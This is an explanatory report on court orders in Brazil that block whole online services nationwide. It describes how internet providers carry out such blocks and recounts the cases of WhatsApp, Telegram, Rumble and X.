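# Court orders that block one online service across a whole country

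## What a nationwide block is and how it is carried out

Alexandre de Moraes (2024), a justice of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (STF), ordered on 30 August that the social network X stop functioning throughout Brazil until it obeyed the court's earlier orders, paid its fines and named a representative in the country. Users in Brazil lost access the next day, according to the news site Brasil de Fato.

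A *blocking order* makes third parties, chiefly internet providers (the companies that connect homes, firms and phones to the internet), stop people in a country from reaching a service. It requires nothing of the company behind the service, which can be based anywhere in the world. That is much of the appeal for a court that the company has ignored. A *whole-service block* covers an entire site or app rather than one page, post or account. A handful of countries have blocked services as large as WhatsApp, Telegram, X and Wikipedia in this way, and their cases are the closest precedents for a court that wants to halt one AI provider.

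Several other measures can look the same to a user. In content removal, the platform itself deletes or hides a post or an account, and the rest of the platform stays available. In geoblocking, the service refuses to serve users in a given country, and internet providers play no part. An administrative block works through the providers, but a government agency gives the order and a judge at most confirms it afterwards, as happened when Turkey blocked Wikipedia in 2017. A general internet shutdown cuts the connection itself, so users lose access to banking, maps and hospital websites as well as the social network. A whole-service block is supposed to leave everything else working, but the way providers carry it out sometimes disrupts other services too.

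### Who does what after the judge signs

Judges in Brazil often order the telecommunications regulator, Anatel, to block a site. Anatel can't do this itself, according to its *Guia sobre Bloqueio de Sites, Aplicativos e Conteúdos na Internet*, a manual for judges, prosecutors and police, because it runs no networks, manages no servers and has no blocking tool of its own. It passes the order to internet providers, answers their technical questions, asks them for proof that they have acted, and tests whether the site is still accessible. Anatel asks judges to send lists of site names as text files or spreadsheets, because names in an image file delay the providers.

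In the X case, Moraes told Anatel's president to act at once and to report back within 24 hours. Correio Braziliense (2024) reported that the agency began sending notices the same day and that each provider had to comply as soon as its notice arrived. Each provider makes the change on its own network, so a block can take effect at different times on different networks. A provider can also refuse, and Fortune (2024) reported that Starlink, the satellite internet company that Elon Musk controls along with X, at first told Anatel informally that it would not comply.

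Anatel points out that providers' networks do not follow the borders of states or court districts, so a block normally covers the whole country. A judge with authority over one town, in a case about one suspect, can therefore cut off a service for everyone in Brazil if the order reaches the national operators.

Removing an app from stores is a separate and slower way to block a service. It mostly stops new installations and updates, so on its own it would have reduced the use of X gradually, over weeks. Moraes gave Apple and Google five days to remove X from their stores, hinder the use of copies already on people's phones, and remove apps for VPNs (virtual private networks, which route a user's traffic through another place, often another country). He gave the companies that run Brazil's main data lines the same deadline. Later that day, 30 August, he suspended this whole part of the order,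 reasoning that X might yet comply and that other companies should not suffer needless disruption in the meantime. X was still blocked because the instruction to Anatel remained in force.

Courts can also apply financial pressure. The STF blocked Starlink's bank accounts to collect the fines that X owed, after finding too little money in the accounts of X's own companies. This put pressure on an owner but did not disconnect any users. A court could in principle also order banks and card networks to stop processing payments to a service, which would hurt a subscription service far more than a free one. The operative part of the X order contained no such instruction.

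### Three ways to cut a service off

The steps of a visit to a website show where a provider can intervene. The user types an address such as exemplo.com/noticias/decisao-judicial. The browser takes the name of the site, exemplo.com, and asks a directory, the Domain Name System (DNS), for the matching number, called an IP address. It connects to the machine at that number, opens an encrypted connection, and only then asks for the particular page. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) is a standard analysis of blocking, written for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design. It sorts the places where a visit can fail into the machines at either end, the network between them, and the directory that helps them find each other. A court usually has no power over the machines at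 either end, but it does have power over the providers, which run the network and, for most of their customers, the directory too.

*A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues) describes many censorship mechanisms used around the world. Three of them explain most of how a nationwide block is carried out.

An internet provider can block a site by **refusing to look up its name**. The provider's DNS server stops returning the site's correct IP address, and the browser shows an error or a notice. Anatel reports that most blocks in Brazil work this way. The method is cheap and quick, and it affects only the named site. It is also easy to get around, because a user or an app can use another DNS server, and Google, Cloudflare and others run free public ones. If a judge expects evasion, Anatel advises extending the order to those public servers so that they also return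 an error to users in Brazil.

**Dropping traffic to the numerical address.** The provider discards everything its customers send to the service's IP address. Customers can't get around this by switching to another directory, but Barnes and colleagues note that a site can do so by setting up a new address and changing one DNS record. Blocking an address also blocks every other site that uses it. Hundreds of sites can share one, either on the same rented server or behind a content delivery network, a company whose servers relay traffic for many sites.

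An internet provider can block a site by filtering connections for the site's name. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, its first message usually includes that name in readable form so that a server hosting many sites can select the right one. Equipment in the provider's network can watch for the name and break the connection. This method leaves other sites at the same IP address reachable and still works when the user has switched to a different DNS server. It takes more work for the provider, which has to inspect the start of every connection instead of editing an entry in a table.

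Collateral blocking is the loss of lawful services that the order did not target, and its main cause is shared addresses. The Internet Society's *Perspectives on Internet Content Blocking* (2025) observes that governments most often propose name and address blocking because both look simple, and that both often do more damage than intended. Anatel therefore advises judges to order an address block only when no milder option exists. The damage can also cross borders, as Barnes and colleagues mention operators that accidentally passed their blocking instructions on to foreign networks.

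Courts end up blocking whole services because of encryption. The part of the address after the site's name, which identifies one article or one video, travels inside the encrypted connection. The provider can see that a customer is visiting a large social network but cannot see which post is on the screen. Anatel compares the service to a building that a provider can close entirely, but not one apartment at a time. To filter single pages, a provider would have to impersonate the site and decrypt the traffic, which Barnes and colleagues warn would break the same protection that people rely on when they visit their bank's website. The Marco Civil, Brazil's internet law of 2014, also rules this out by forbidding providers to inspect the contents of their customers' traffic.

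A judge who wants one post removed has to ask the platform, which can find and delete it in minutes. If the platform refuses, internet providers can't block just that post. They can only block the entire service or leave it alone. A dispute over a few accounts can therefore end with millions of people losing access to a network, even though no one intended that.

A VPN bypasses all three methods. The provider can see an encrypted connection to a server abroad, but not the traffic inside it, including DNS lookups. Moraes set a fine of R$50,000 a day for any person or company that used a VPN or similar workaround to keep using X. The technical sources differ on how much this evasion matters. Anatel regards it as uncommon among ordinary users. Barnes and colleagues expect it to grow, because the tools for evading a block get better and easier to use the longer the block lasts. They cite research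 on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, which found that blocking had no lasting net effect on illegal downloading. I would be cautious about applying that example to the big platforms.

A downloader can switch to another pirate site and lose nothing, but a social network is of little use to someone whose friends and customers have left it.

### What stays out of reach

During a nationwide block, the company's servers keep running, its staff keep working, and users in other countries notice no change. The company loses its audience in the blocked country and the income from it, but regains both as soon as internet providers undo the block. In Brazil, X announced on 17 August that it was closing its local operations, and said in the same statement that the service remained available there. The service could continue because the local firm had never run the platform. The firm had told the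 court that only the companies abroad could control how X operated. Since the court could not shut the service down through the local firm, it turned to internet providers to block access.

### Stopping a harm and forcing obedience

Courts block online services for two purposes. The first is to stop harm that the service causes. *Origens de Bloqueio* (Ayub, 2026) lists piracy, fraud, hate speech and false news among the harms that Brazilian blocking orders cite. The second is to compel a company to do something, such as delete accounts or hand over data, by blocking its service if it refuses.

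A single order can serve both purposes, and the X order did. Moraes justified its urgency by the racist and antidemocratic material that he expected extremist groups to keep spreading on X before the 2024 municipal elections. He justified acting at all by X's repeated disobedience and unpaid fines, and he described the earlier fines and summonses as useless, which treats the block as the next step in increasing pressure. The terms for lifting the block are stronger evidence of its purpose than either argument. X could return once it complied, paid its fines and named a representative, even if extremists went on using it through accounts that no order covered, so the order was mainly a block to compel.

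What counts as success depends on the block's purpose. If a court blocks a service to stop a harm, the block is less successful with every user who gets around it with a VPN or finds the same harm on another site. If the court is trying to make the company obey an order, these users matter much less, as long as the company loses enough to give in. This kind of block can only work if the company is able to comply. A messaging company cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the people in the conversation can decrypt, so no length of block will make it produce them. It also matters whether the court tried milder pressure first and whether it restored the service promptly once the company obeyed.

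### What the evidence can show

Court files are the best source for the reasons, dates and conditions of a block, and press summaries are a poor substitute. For example, the X order required Anatel to act immediately and report to the court within 24 hours. Correio Braziliense described the 24 hours as the time allowed for notifying the operators, and DW as the time allowed for carrying out the order. Reading only the original order can also mislead, because it gave Apple and Google five days to remove the app, a duty that Moraes suspended within hours. The text of an order also cannot show whether every provider complied.

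Network measurements can show which providers blocked a service, when, and by which method. Devices inside the country try to reach the service and record how the attempt fails. The measurements cover only networks where someone is running a test, so small providers tend to be missing. A failed connection can also result from an ordinary fault or from geoblocking by the service itself.

User data, such as VPN downloads, visits to rival services and surveys, show what people did after the service was blocked, but they are the hardest data to interpret. A person in São Paulo who reaches X through a server in Miami appears to be in Miami, so traffic figures by country overstate how many people a block has kept out. Download counts do not show how many people who installed a VPN used it to reach the blocked service.

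## Court records: WhatsApp in Brazil, 2015–2016

Four criminal judges in Brazil ordered nationwide blocks of WhatsApp between February 2015 and July 2016. About 100 million Brazilians, nearly half the population, used the messaging app, which Facebook had bought in 2014. Each judge wanted the messages of people under criminal investigation and ordered a block after the company failed to supply them. Phone and internet companies carried out three of the orders.

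| Court | Investigation | Length ordered | Time in force | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teresina, Piauí (February 2015) | Sexual images of children | Temporary, length not public | None | Piauí state court |
| São Bernardo do Campo, São Paulo (December 2015) | Sealed, reportedly a drug gang | 48 hours | About 12 hours | São Paulo state court |
| Lagarto, Sergipe (May 2016) | Interstate drug trafficking | 72 hours | About a day | Sergipe state court |
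| Duque de Caxias, Rio de Janeiro (July 2016) | Sealed | Until WhatsApp complied | About five hours | Chief justice of the STF |

The criminal files are sealed, so the most detailed account of all four orders comes from WhatsApp itself. In a filing to Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (STF), the company listed the courts, dates, lengths and reversals (WhatsApp, 2017). It was arguing its own case, but it quoted the appeal judges from numbered decisions, and press reports from the time agree with the filing on nearly all the facts.

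### Two orders in 2015

The first order came from Luiz de Moura Correia, a judge in Teresina, in a case about sexual images of children on WhatsApp (Lehman 2015, *Judge orders suspension of WhatsApp in Brazil*). Providers had 24 hours to act. The digital rights group EFF reported that Correia told journalists he wanted to compel the company to assist. Brazil's internet steering committee, CGI.br, quoted his technical instructions in *Nota de Esclarecimento em razão de decisão da justiça do Piauí*. Providers had to cut off whatsapp.com and whatsapp.net, all their subdomains, any other domain containing either name, and every IP address linked to them.

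Nobody lost access to WhatsApp. Santos (2017), in *Code Is Law?*, attributes this to a petition that the telecoms company GVT and others filed with the Piauí state court. Judge Raimundo Nonato da Costa Alencar suspended the order on 26 February. He thought the police had plenty of other ways to investigate, and compared the block to stopping all letters and parcels because traffickers might be posting drugs. Sources disagree on the date of the original order. Global Voices, a citizen journalism network, gives 11 February, while WhatsApp gives 25 February, which may be when the news came out.

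The first block that users noticed came from a criminal court in São Bernardo do Campo, in São Paulo state. On 11 December 2015 the court signed an order to block WhatsApp for 48 hours, and the app stopped working on the 17th. The state court system told the press that WhatsApp had ignored two earlier orders that year and that prosecutors had then asked for the block (Barchfield, 2015, *WhatsApp back online in Brazil after temporarily block*).

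Xavier de Souza, a judge of the São Paulo state court, lifted the block after about 12 hours. He blamed WhatsApp's inaction for the dispute, but found it unreasonable that millions of users should suffer for it while the lower court still had other means to try. Reisinger (2015), in *How the WhatsApp Ban Caused ‘A Sad Day’ in Brazil*, mistakenly names de Souza as the judge who imposed the block.

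The phone companies ordered to block WhatsApp had complained for months that it took their revenue from texts and calls without paying the charges they paid, and the head of Telefônica Brasil had called it a pirate operator. In Piauí, telecoms companies had gone to court to stop a block. In December the biggest operators put up little resistance, Barchfield reported, though their association denied having asked for the order. No evidence shows that the commercial dispute affected how they carried out the order. Reisinger adds that they found the block difficult because so many people used the app and the deadline was short.

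Users moved quickly to other apps. Telegram claimed 1.5 million new Brazilian users that day, and Viber, another messaging app, claimed a 2,000 percent rise in use over 12 hours. Switching was harder for people who relied on WhatsApp groups for work. A manager at a household goods firm told Barchfield that her team had gone back to email.

### An arrest, then a block from Lagarto

In March 2016, before he ordered a block on WhatsApp, Marcel Maia Montalvão, the criminal judge of Lagarto, a small town in Sergipe, had federal police detain Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice president for Latin America. Montalvão cited repeated disobedience of court orders in a drug trafficking case. Dzodan spent a day in custody before an appeal court released him, according to *WhatsApp, Used by 100 Million Brazilians, Was Shut Down Nationwide Today* (2016), an Intercept article posted on the Igarapé Institute's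 site. Dzodan said afterwards that phones encrypted the messages sent between them and that nobody had a stored copy to hand over.

Dzodan probably could not have complied even if WhatsApp had been able to. Facebook's Brazilian firm maintained that a separate company ran WhatsApp and that the Brazilian firm could neither access nor control the app. Justice Edson Fachin recorded this position in October 2016 in the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Decisão de convocação de audiência pública para discutir o bloqueio do aplicativo*. Fines were hard to enforce for the same reason. The Brazilian firm told Fachin that several courts had found it unlawful to freeze its bank accounts over fines for WhatsApp's disobedience.

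Montalvão's blocking order was dated 26 April. The Federal Police had requested it, and the state prosecutors supported it. It reached the operators on 2 May and took effect at 2 p.m. Each operator faced a fine of R$500,000 for every day it failed to comply. This was ten times the daily fine that the Duque de Caxias court set against the company itself, although the operators had never been asked for any messages.

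Facebook asked the Sergipe state court to restore the service. The first judge to consider the request, Cezário Siqueira Neto, refused. He noted that the dispute went back to 2015 and that the company had never sent specialists to discuss with the judge and the police whether the interception was feasible. He suggested that Facebook might have preferred to let chaos break out and put pressure on the courts. A day later his colleague Ricardo Múcio Santana de Abreu Lima lifted the block, citing "social chaos" across the country and the lack of any sign that WhatsApp could supply or decrypt the messages, at least for the time being. He also remarked that the message had been delivered by then, apparently viewing the 24-hour block as a sufficient warning.

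The Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees Brazil's judges, opened a disciplinary file on Montalvão to decide whether he had committed misconduct by ordering the block. The file, *Reclamação Disciplinar 0002002-11.2016.2.00.0000* (2016), mentions attacks that followed the block and took the Sergipe court's website offline. The council closed the file in August 2016. The block also prompted two constitutional cases in the STF, ADPF 403 and ADI 5527.

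### The judges' case for blocking

On 19 July 2016, Judge Daniela Barbosa Assumpção de Souza ordered the last of the four blocks. Her court was in Duque de Caxias, a separate city north of Rio de Janeiro, though some reports place it in Rio de Janeiro, which is correct only for the state. Because the earlier blocks had caused indignation, she separated her reasons from the sealed investigation so that everyone affected could read them. Those reasons, in 2ª Vara Criminal da Comarca de Duque de Caxias (2016), are the fullest defence of blocking by any of the four judges.

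Barbosa had already used the milder steps. Her first order for the messages came with a fine of R$50,000 a day and a warning that disobedience could lead to charges of obstruction and to suspension of the service. She had it served three times. WhatsApp answered by email in English, asked for further letters in English too, and put five questions, including what crime the police were investigating. Barbosa was furious about the language and thought the company was treating Brazil as a banana republic. She also had a more substantial objection. If the obstacle was purely technical, why did WhatsApp need to know the crime? (Two of the other questions, about which accounts and what data the police wanted, are easier to defend.)

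WhatsApp Inc. had no office in Brazil, and Facebook Brazil had an office but claimed no power over WhatsApp. She next argued that if a court accepted both positions, nobody would have to answer for a service with 100 million Brazilian users. She cited decisions in which other courts had held the local Facebook firm answerable. She also relied on Article 11 of the Marco Civil, which applies Brazilian law to a foreign company that serves the Brazilian public or has a sister company in the country.

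On privacy, Barbosa pointed out that courts have long ordered the interception of phone calls, letters and email in individual cases, and that people still trust those services. She saw no reason to exempt a messaging app. The prosecutor in her case said criminals had noticed the exemption, and that suspects now discussed anything useful to investigators on WhatsApp instead of by phone. She asked people who missed the app to remember the victims of the crimes that police could not investigate. Later, in her reply to the STF, Barbosa denied that the block had violated anyone's right to communicate, since users had equivalent apps and other ways to communicate.

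The judge also rejected the claim that compliance was impossible. Federal and state police experts had told the courts that it was possible, and Google had once obeyed orders in Brazil after first insisting that it couldn't. She held that, in any case, a company that offers a service in Brazil must equip itself to obey Brazilian courts or lose the right to offer that service.

In a brief to the Supreme Federal Court (STF), the national judges' association argued that WhatsApp, not the judges, had caused the suspensions by choosing to build encryption that it could not undo (Associação dos Magistrados Brasileiros, 2018). The constitution protects private communications but lets courts order interception in criminal cases. The association interpreted this to mean that a system that defeats every such order is unlawful.

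### What WhatsApp said it could not do

WhatsApp said it had nothing to hand over because it kept no copies of messages after delivering them and, due to end-to-end encryption, could not read the messages its servers carried.

Barbosa tried to get round both obstacles by asking only for new messages. She wanted WhatsApp to disable the encryption key and divert the suspects' messages to the police in real time, before encryption, as phone companies do with calls. Phone companies can do this because their equipment carries conversations in a form they can listen to. A WhatsApp message is already encrypted when it leaves the phone, so the company never receives it in readable form. To comply, WhatsApp would have had to change the software on the suspects' phones or find some way of adding the police as a hidden recipient.

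The technical dispute was whether WhatsApp could have complied, and no court had settled it before any of the blocks. When Fachin called a public hearing, he asked whether WhatsApp could switch off encryption for particular users, and whether the feature that shows a person's chats on a computer could also mirror them to a device in police hands. If either was possible, WhatsApp could comply by altering its product. The company's public statements mixed claims that it could not comply with refusals to do so. During the May block, its chief executive, Jan Koum, wrote that not even WhatsApp could read the messages, and then that it had "no intention of compromising the security" of its users. The Next Web's *WhatsApp is blocked in Brazil for its 100m local users* (2016) carried the statement in full.

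WhatsApp did not finish extending end-to-end encryption to everything users sent until April 2016, after the first two orders and Dzodan's arrest. In 2015 some traffic still travelled without it, and WhatsApp may have been able to copy part of what passed through its servers. Because the files are sealed, outsiders can't tell whether that part included the suspects' messages. WhatsApp's claim that it could not comply is therefore weaker for the São Bernardo do Campo order than for the two in 2016.

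The courts had two consistent ways to treat such a claim. They could have independent experts test it first, and punish the company only if it was false. WhatsApp offered Barbosa an expert to prove its point, but she treated the offer as another evasion. Alternatively, the courts could hold the company to a duty to design a service that police can tap. Barbosa and the judges' association came close to saying it had such a duty. But that duty would apply to every end-to-end encrypted app in the country, and a judge in one drug or gang case is badly placed to create it. Enforcing it against WhatsApp alone would also have been odd while its users moved to rivals, some of which offered encryption too.

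### The reasons for lifting the July block

Barbosa's block began at 2 p.m., according to the head of the telecoms companies' union, who spoke to the news site G1 (cited in Smith, 2016, *Brazilian judge blocks WhatsApp nationwide*). Soon after seven that evening, Richter (2016), in *Supreme Court lifts suspension on WhatsApp in Brazil*, reported that Ricardo Lewandowski, the chief justice of the STF, had just struck it down. Service was to return as the operators received notice. The PPS, a political party, had asked him to intervene through the constitutional case it had brought after the Lagarto block.

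In a provisional and cautious decision, Lewandowski said that so broad a suspension seemed to violate freedom of expression and communication, which the Marco Civil lists among its principles along with the stability and working order of the network. He considered a nationwide suspension disproportionate, at the very least, to the reason behind it. It left millions of people unable to reach each other and unsure whether the app would work from one day to the next. He expressly declined to decide whether WhatsApp had to reveal the messages, which was a highly complex technical matter on which the court had no specific studies, according to a court statement quoted in *Supreme Court Gives WhatsApp Back to Millions of Brazilians* (Meyer, 2016). He therefore rejected Barbosa's remedy without ruling on her complaint about disobedience.

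At almost the same time, Roberto Távora, a judge of the Rio de Janeiro state court, suspended the order on the companies' own appeal. According to his ruling, Barbosa was seeking data from nine phone lines. Távora found it unreasonable to harm millions of people for that and suggested raising the fine instead.

WhatsApp built its filing to the STF on these reversals. It left encryption for the public hearing and argued that blocks would be unlawful even if it could have complied. Its main points were these:

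- A block does not help the police. Suspects move to another encrypted app, perhaps one from a country that refuses to cooperate with Brazil at all.
- Investigators have milder options, such as seizing phones, searching cloud storage and using informers. Before the 2016 Olympics, police arrested suspected terrorists with the help of an undercover agent who had obtained their conversations.
- Users lose a channel that other apps can't replace, because their contacts are not there. Police forces took crime reports through WhatsApp and courts sent summonses with it.
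- The company loses customers to rivals that happen not to be blocked.
- The Marco Civil allows judges to suspend the collection, storage and processing of data when these break the law. It does not mention suspending an app, and a company that declines to reveal messages is hardly violating its users' privacy.

The filing also claimed that the blocks breached a rule against suspending anyone's internet connection, which is a weak argument because users stayed online. WhatsApp argued, somewhat inconsistently, that other apps were useless to ordinary people but adequate for criminals. This has some merit, because a small gang can agree on a new app much faster than a family of forty can. Barbosa's position had the opposite problem, because if other apps were good enough to make the block harmless, her suspects could use them too.

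### No sign of the messages

Nothing in the public record suggests that any of the four orders produced the data. Every block ended because a higher court lifted it, not because WhatsApp complied. Fachin's summary, written three months after the last block, sets out what both trial judges, the Federal Police and Facebook told the Supremo Tribunal Federal, and it mentions no messages handed over. The police and the judges were defending the blocks there, so they had good reason to report any success. Barbosa's court told Fachin that it had taken no further step on the matter after the reversals. WhatsApp may have disclosed data in one of the sealed cases, but it was still contesting the principle in 2017.

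Defenders of the orders could reply that the blocks were too short to show whether they would work. The longest lasted about a day, which a company with a billion users worldwide can withstand. Several weeks without Brazil might have persuaded WhatsApp to redesign the app, though even then it could not have recovered the messages that the suspects had already sent. But blocks hurt WhatsApp because so many Brazilians used it, and that also made them hard for a court to sustain. With 100 million people cut off, the appeal judges came under pressure within hours, well before WhatsApp could have lost enough to change its mind.

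## Court records: Telegram and Rumble in Brazil, 2022–2025

In March 2022, STF judge Alexandre de Moraes, who later suspended X, ordered a block on the messaging app Telegram. Within three days, the court got nearly everything it had asked of the company, unlike the judges in the WhatsApp cases. Moraes mainly wanted Telegram to take down accounts and posts, which it could do easily, rather than hand over encrypted messages.

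In 2025 Moraes suspended Rumble, a North American video platform, in the same case, Petition 9.935, and over the same blogger. Rumble's chief executive refused to comply.

### The orders Telegram ignored

The blogger was Allan dos Santos, a supporter of then President Jair Bolsonaro who had moved to the United States. Brazilian police accused him of threats, defamation, incitement and belonging to a criminal organisation. In October 2021 Moraes ordered YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and Twitter to block his accounts, and they did. Dos Santos opened new ones and kept publishing on Telegram, which was based in Dubai and had no office in Brazil. Correio Braziliense's *“Desprezo” do Telegram é punido com suspensão* (2022) reported that the app was on 53 percent of the country's mobile phones. Telegram groups could hold up to 200,000 people, and Bolsonaro's channel had more than a million subscribers.

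Congresso em Foco's *Governo recorre para liberar Telegram* describes the events before the block. In August 2021 Bolsonaro posted confidential material about a hacking attack on Brazil's electoral court, to cast doubt on the voting machines. The court asked Telegram to remove the post, but Telegram did not respond. In January 2022 Moraes ordered Telegram to block three of dos Santos's accounts, and it again did not respond.

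In late February, Moraes threatened Telegram with a 48-hour ban and a fine, according to MercoPress' *Blogger’s Telegram channels banned in Brazil as per STF ruling* (2022). This time Telegram acted, but it only hid the channels from users in Brazil. Dos Santos opened another channel the same day. Moraes ordered Telegram to block that one on 8 March, but Telegram did not respond. It had also failed to hand over dos Santos's registration details or stop him collecting money through the app.

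The Federal Police then asked for a suspension. Moraes signed the order on 17 March, and the public learned of it the next day. The order suspended Telegram in Brazil until it obeyed the outstanding orders, paid its fines and named a representative, according to Stabroek News' *Brazil’s Supreme Court suspends Telegram messaging app in the country* (2022). Anatel had 24 hours to implement the block. The Brazilian Report lists Claro, Oi, Tim and Vivo among the providers named in the order. Apple and Google had to remove the app from their stores and stop it working on phones. *Brazil Bans Telegram Over Disinformation Concerns* (Nicas, 2022) gives their deadline as five days.

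Reports of the fines differ. Congresso em Foco reports R$500,000 a day for Telegram. The Brazilian Report reports R$100,000 a day for failing to carry out the order, plus fines for people who used technical workarounds, while Correio Braziliense says the R$100,000 fine applied to anyone who tried to get around the order. Some of these figures may apply to different parties.

The federal government opposed the block, although its police had requested it. The government's chief lawyer, Bruno Bianco, asked the STF to rule that the Marco Civil allows sanctions for violating users' privacy but not for disobeying a judge. WhatsApp had made much the same argument in 2017. Moraes revoked the order before Bianco's request could affect it.

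### What Telegram did in three days

Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, apologised publicly on 18 March for the company's "negligence". He said that Telegram had obeyed the February order and given the court a dedicated email address for future requests, but had missed the order of 8 March because the court kept using an old general address. He wrote that Telegram had now found and carried out the order, and he asked for time to appoint a representative.

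This could explain one missed order, but not Telegram's long silence towards Brazilian officials. I-CONnect's *You Want It Darker*, a post on a constitutional law blog, calls the excuse shallow because the electoral court had also tried to reach Telegram in 2020 and December 2021. The post describes ignoring governments as part of the company's business strategy. The police had similarly told Moraes that Telegram presented its refusal to cooperate as an advantage over other apps.

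Moraes nevertheless gave the company another chance. On 19 March he noted that it had complied in part and was now in contact with the court, and he allowed 24 hours for the rest. Congresso em Foco lists four outstanding demands. The court notified Telegram at 16:44 that Saturday, and the company reported that it had finished at 14:45 on Sunday, according to Portela (2022), in *Moraes libera uso do Telegram*. It had done the following:

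- It named Alan Campos Elias Thomaz, a lawyer specialising in digital law, as its representative and said that he had direct access to senior management.
- It removed Bolsonaro's post about the hacking inquiry and left a notice that the post had violated local law.
- Moraes had also demanded that it block a channel called claudiolessajornalista and supply the owner's registration data, and he accepted that it had complied.
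- It described its measures against false news. Staff would check the 100 most popular Brazilian channels by hand every day, which covered 95 percent of views of public messages in the country. Telegram would also label inaccurate posts and promote verified information.
- It stopped people whose channels the courts had found illegal from opening new ones, and said it had already applied this to dos Santos.

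The monitoring went further than the demand, which required Telegram only to tell the court what it was doing about disinformation, according to the text reproduced by Congresso em Foco. The restriction on new channels dealt with the problem that had made the February compliance almost useless. However, one of the original conditions, payment of the fines, seems to have been dropped. The list of 19 March did not mention the unpaid fines, and press accounts of the revocation do not report any payment.

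Moraes revoked the suspension on Sunday 20 March. Congresso em Foco (2022) reported that some operators had told customers Telegram would stop working on Monday. Most users therefore never lost access, though a few may have. The Internet Society's *A missed message Telegram is suspended in Brasil* presents tests from OONI, a project that measures internet censorship with volunteers' help. On 19 and 20 March, most tests in Brazil reached Telegram, but some failed on several small networks, including Varzea, V1 and Javas Telecom. The article inconsistently states both that Brazilians lost the app for two days and that the order ended before services were cut. The tests support the second statement for nearly all users, and there are too few of them to confirm a block even on the small networks.

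### Telegram after the threat

Telegram stayed in contact with Brazilian institutions. In the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Memorando de Entendimento* for the 2022 elections, it agreed to verify the electoral court's channel and tell Brazilian users about it. It also attended a meeting of platforms that Moraes chaired at that court in March 2023, according to his order, published by the Supremo Tribunal Federal (2023). More than four years after the threatened block, Telegram's *Plano de conformidade* set out how it would follow the electoral court's rules of July 2026 on its public features. Under the plan, Telegram does not monitor private messages.

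But Telegram did not obey every order. On 13 January 2023 Moraes ordered it to block the channel of Nikolas Ferreira, a congressman-elect who supported Bolsonaro, or pay R$100,000 a day. Telegram resisted, and this time Moraes fined the company instead of blocking the app. Brasil de Fato reported a fine of R$1.2 million, equal to twelve days at that rate. Moraes (2023) had the demand for payment served on Thomaz in person and sent to an email address Telegram had supplied. The arrangements of March 2022 were working, so the company could no longer blame a lost message for not complying.

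### The federal court in Espírito Santo, April 2023

A different court ordered the next block of Telegram. On 19 April 2023, as part of a police investigation of neo-Nazi groups, a federal judge in the state of Espírito Santo ordered the company to identify everyone linked to a channel called Movimento Anti-Semita Brasileiro and a chat group called Frente Anti-Semita. OONI's *Brazil* lists the details the court demanded for each user: name, official ID number, profile picture, email and home addresses, bank and card details, linked devices, trusted phone numbers, and the IP address and time at which the account was created. The fine for refusing was R$100,000 a day or 5 percent of Telegram's annual gross income in Brazil, whichever was lower.

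Telegram answered that the chat group no longer existed and that it could not recover the members' data. On 26 April, the judge ordered a block. TradingView's *Brazilian Federal Judge Orders Temporary Blocking of Telegram*, a brief item on a financial markets site, reported that providers carried out the block, that Apple and Google also received orders, and that the fine rose to R$1 million a day.

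The claim that Telegram could not comply differed from WhatsApp's. OONI's list contains account data, not conversations, and Telegram's groups do not use end-to-end encryption. Reason Foundation's *How Brazil's X ban signals growing control over online free speech*, a commentary from an American libertarian think tank, instead describes the court as seeking the contents of conversations, which end-to-end encryption made impossible to supply. Telegram could probably have supplied some of the listed items for an existing group, such as phone numbers, but it had less reason to hold others, such as home addresses and bank details, for users of a free messaging app. Blocking the service could not establish whether Telegram could still retrieve anything about a deleted group.

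The block lasted about three days. On 29 April Flávio Lucas, a judge on the regional federal appeal court, restored the service because the suspension affected huge numbers of people with no connection to the investigation. His decision resembles the ones that lifted the WhatsApp blocks, but he kept the daily fine, so Telegram remained under financial pressure.

On 9 May, less than two weeks later, Telegram sent its Brazilian users a message attacking a bill to regulate online platforms and claiming the bill would end freedom of expression. The next day Moraes gave the company one hour to delete the message and send a retraction, or face another block, this time for 72 hours, and a fine of R$500,000 an hour, Congresso em Foco reported. Telegram sent the retraction, which Moraes had written, within hours.

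The threat succeeded without anyone losing access, but Moraes had used it to make a company call its own political opinion disinformation. *O caso Telegram nem tanto ao mar nem tanto a terra* (2023), an article in the Brazilian legal publication JOTA, objected that the suspension would have restricted millions of people who had done nothing illegal. It also argued that the order undermined the government's own efforts to make platforms more accountable. A threat that works quickly also leaves little time to appeal, which matters more when the demand is doubtful.

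### Rumble refuses

Dos Santos's account on Rumble became active again in February 2025. According to *Petição 9.935 Distrito Federal*, Judge Moraes ordered the company on 9 February to block the account, prevent dos Santos from opening another and stop paying him, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day it failed to comply. This was the only account at issue in the steps that led to the suspension.

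The court struggled to serve its orders on Rumble. An official delivered the first to a Brazilian lawyer on 10 February. The lawyer's firm replied that it could represent Rumble in litigation but had no power to receive summonses for it. The firm resigned on 17 February. Two days later, Moraes gave Rumble 48 hours to name a representative with full powers or face suspension. A court official emailed the order to a Rumble employee that evening and again the next afternoon. The emails arrived, but nobody answered or confirmed reading them.

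Rumble's chief executive, Chris Pavlovski, knew about the orders. On 19 February he wrote to Moraes on X that Rumble would not obey the orders, which he called illegal, and would see him in court. The next day he acknowledged receiving another order and told Moraes that he had no authority over Rumble in the United States unless he went through the American government. Moraes took these posts to mean that Rumble would not comply. He signed the suspension at 18:07 on 21 February, about an hour and a half before 48 hours had passed since the first email.

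Rumble could return once it obeyed all the orders in the case, paid its fines and named a representative, although Reason Foundation calls this a permanent ban. Anatel had to act immediately and report within 24 hours. Unlike the Telegram order, the Rumble order did not require Apple or Google to act and set no fine for users who bypassed the block.

Some of the reasoning was careless. Moraes wrote that Rumble was under investigation in the European Union and Australia, and took this as proof that Rumble disrespected the sovereignty of several countries. The news article he cited for both claims was about the platform X. The error weakens the broader case that Rumble was dangerous, but it does not affect the finding that Rumble had disobeyed him, which Pavlovski's own posts confirmed.

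On 19 February, before the suspension, Rumble and Trump Media, the company behind Donald Trump's social network, sued Moraes in federal court in Florida. On 25 February the judge declined to issue an emergency order, finding it unnecessary because Moraes had not served his demands through the treaties between the two countries and nobody had tried to enforce the demands in the United States. A victory in the case could protect Rumble's American business from the demands but could not restore access in Brazil, where internet providers must obey Brazilian courts.

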